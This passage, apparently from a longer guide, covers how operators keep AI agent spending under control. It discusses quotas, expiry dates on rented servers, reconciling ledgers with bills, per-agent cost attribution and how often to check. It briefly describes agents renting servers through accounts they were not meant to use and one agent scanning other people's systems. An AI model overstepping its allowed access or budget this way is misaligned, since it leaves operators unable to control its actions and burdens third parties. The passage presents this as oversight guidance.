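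A quota, like a concurrency limit on runs, doesn't cap the total. A permitted server that costs 30 cents an hour will cost $2,628 if it runs for a year, so rented resources also need an expiry date. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS has introduced a gateway that enforces dollar budgets before a request reaches a model. Those budgets cover model calls through the gateway, but servers need separate limits.

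The operator can find spending that escaped every limit by comparing the ledger with the actual bills. Suppose the ledger shows $400 for a month, the model provider's invoice is $430, and AWS has charged $600 for servers. The $30 difference may come from prices or timing, but the ledger has no entries for the $600, so the operator needs to find out which agent rented the servers and how. The comparison has to include accounts that the agents aren't supposed to use, because the subscription at Improvado would have shown nothing unusual.

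Bills are easier to compare if they identify the agent responsible. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) describes a feature that attributes the cost of model calls to individual agents, applications or users. It depends on the customer giving each one a separate identity in AWS. If 161 scripts shared one identity, the bill would still show a single total for them.

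The comparison also has to happen often enough. Citing the *Financial Times*, Jacobs reports in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* that Amazon spent that sum using a Claude model to match author information with product listings, and took five months to notice that the project was 860% over budget. Those figures imply a budget of about $187,500. If Amazon spent the money evenly over the five months, it spent $360,000 in the first, so a check at the end of that month would have found the overrun before Amazon spent the other $1.44 million.

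No bill includes the time DN42's members spent dealing with the agent, or any load its scans put on their machines. An operator whose agents contact other people's systems should therefore give those people a way to report a problem, and someone should have the authority to stop the agent when a report arrives.
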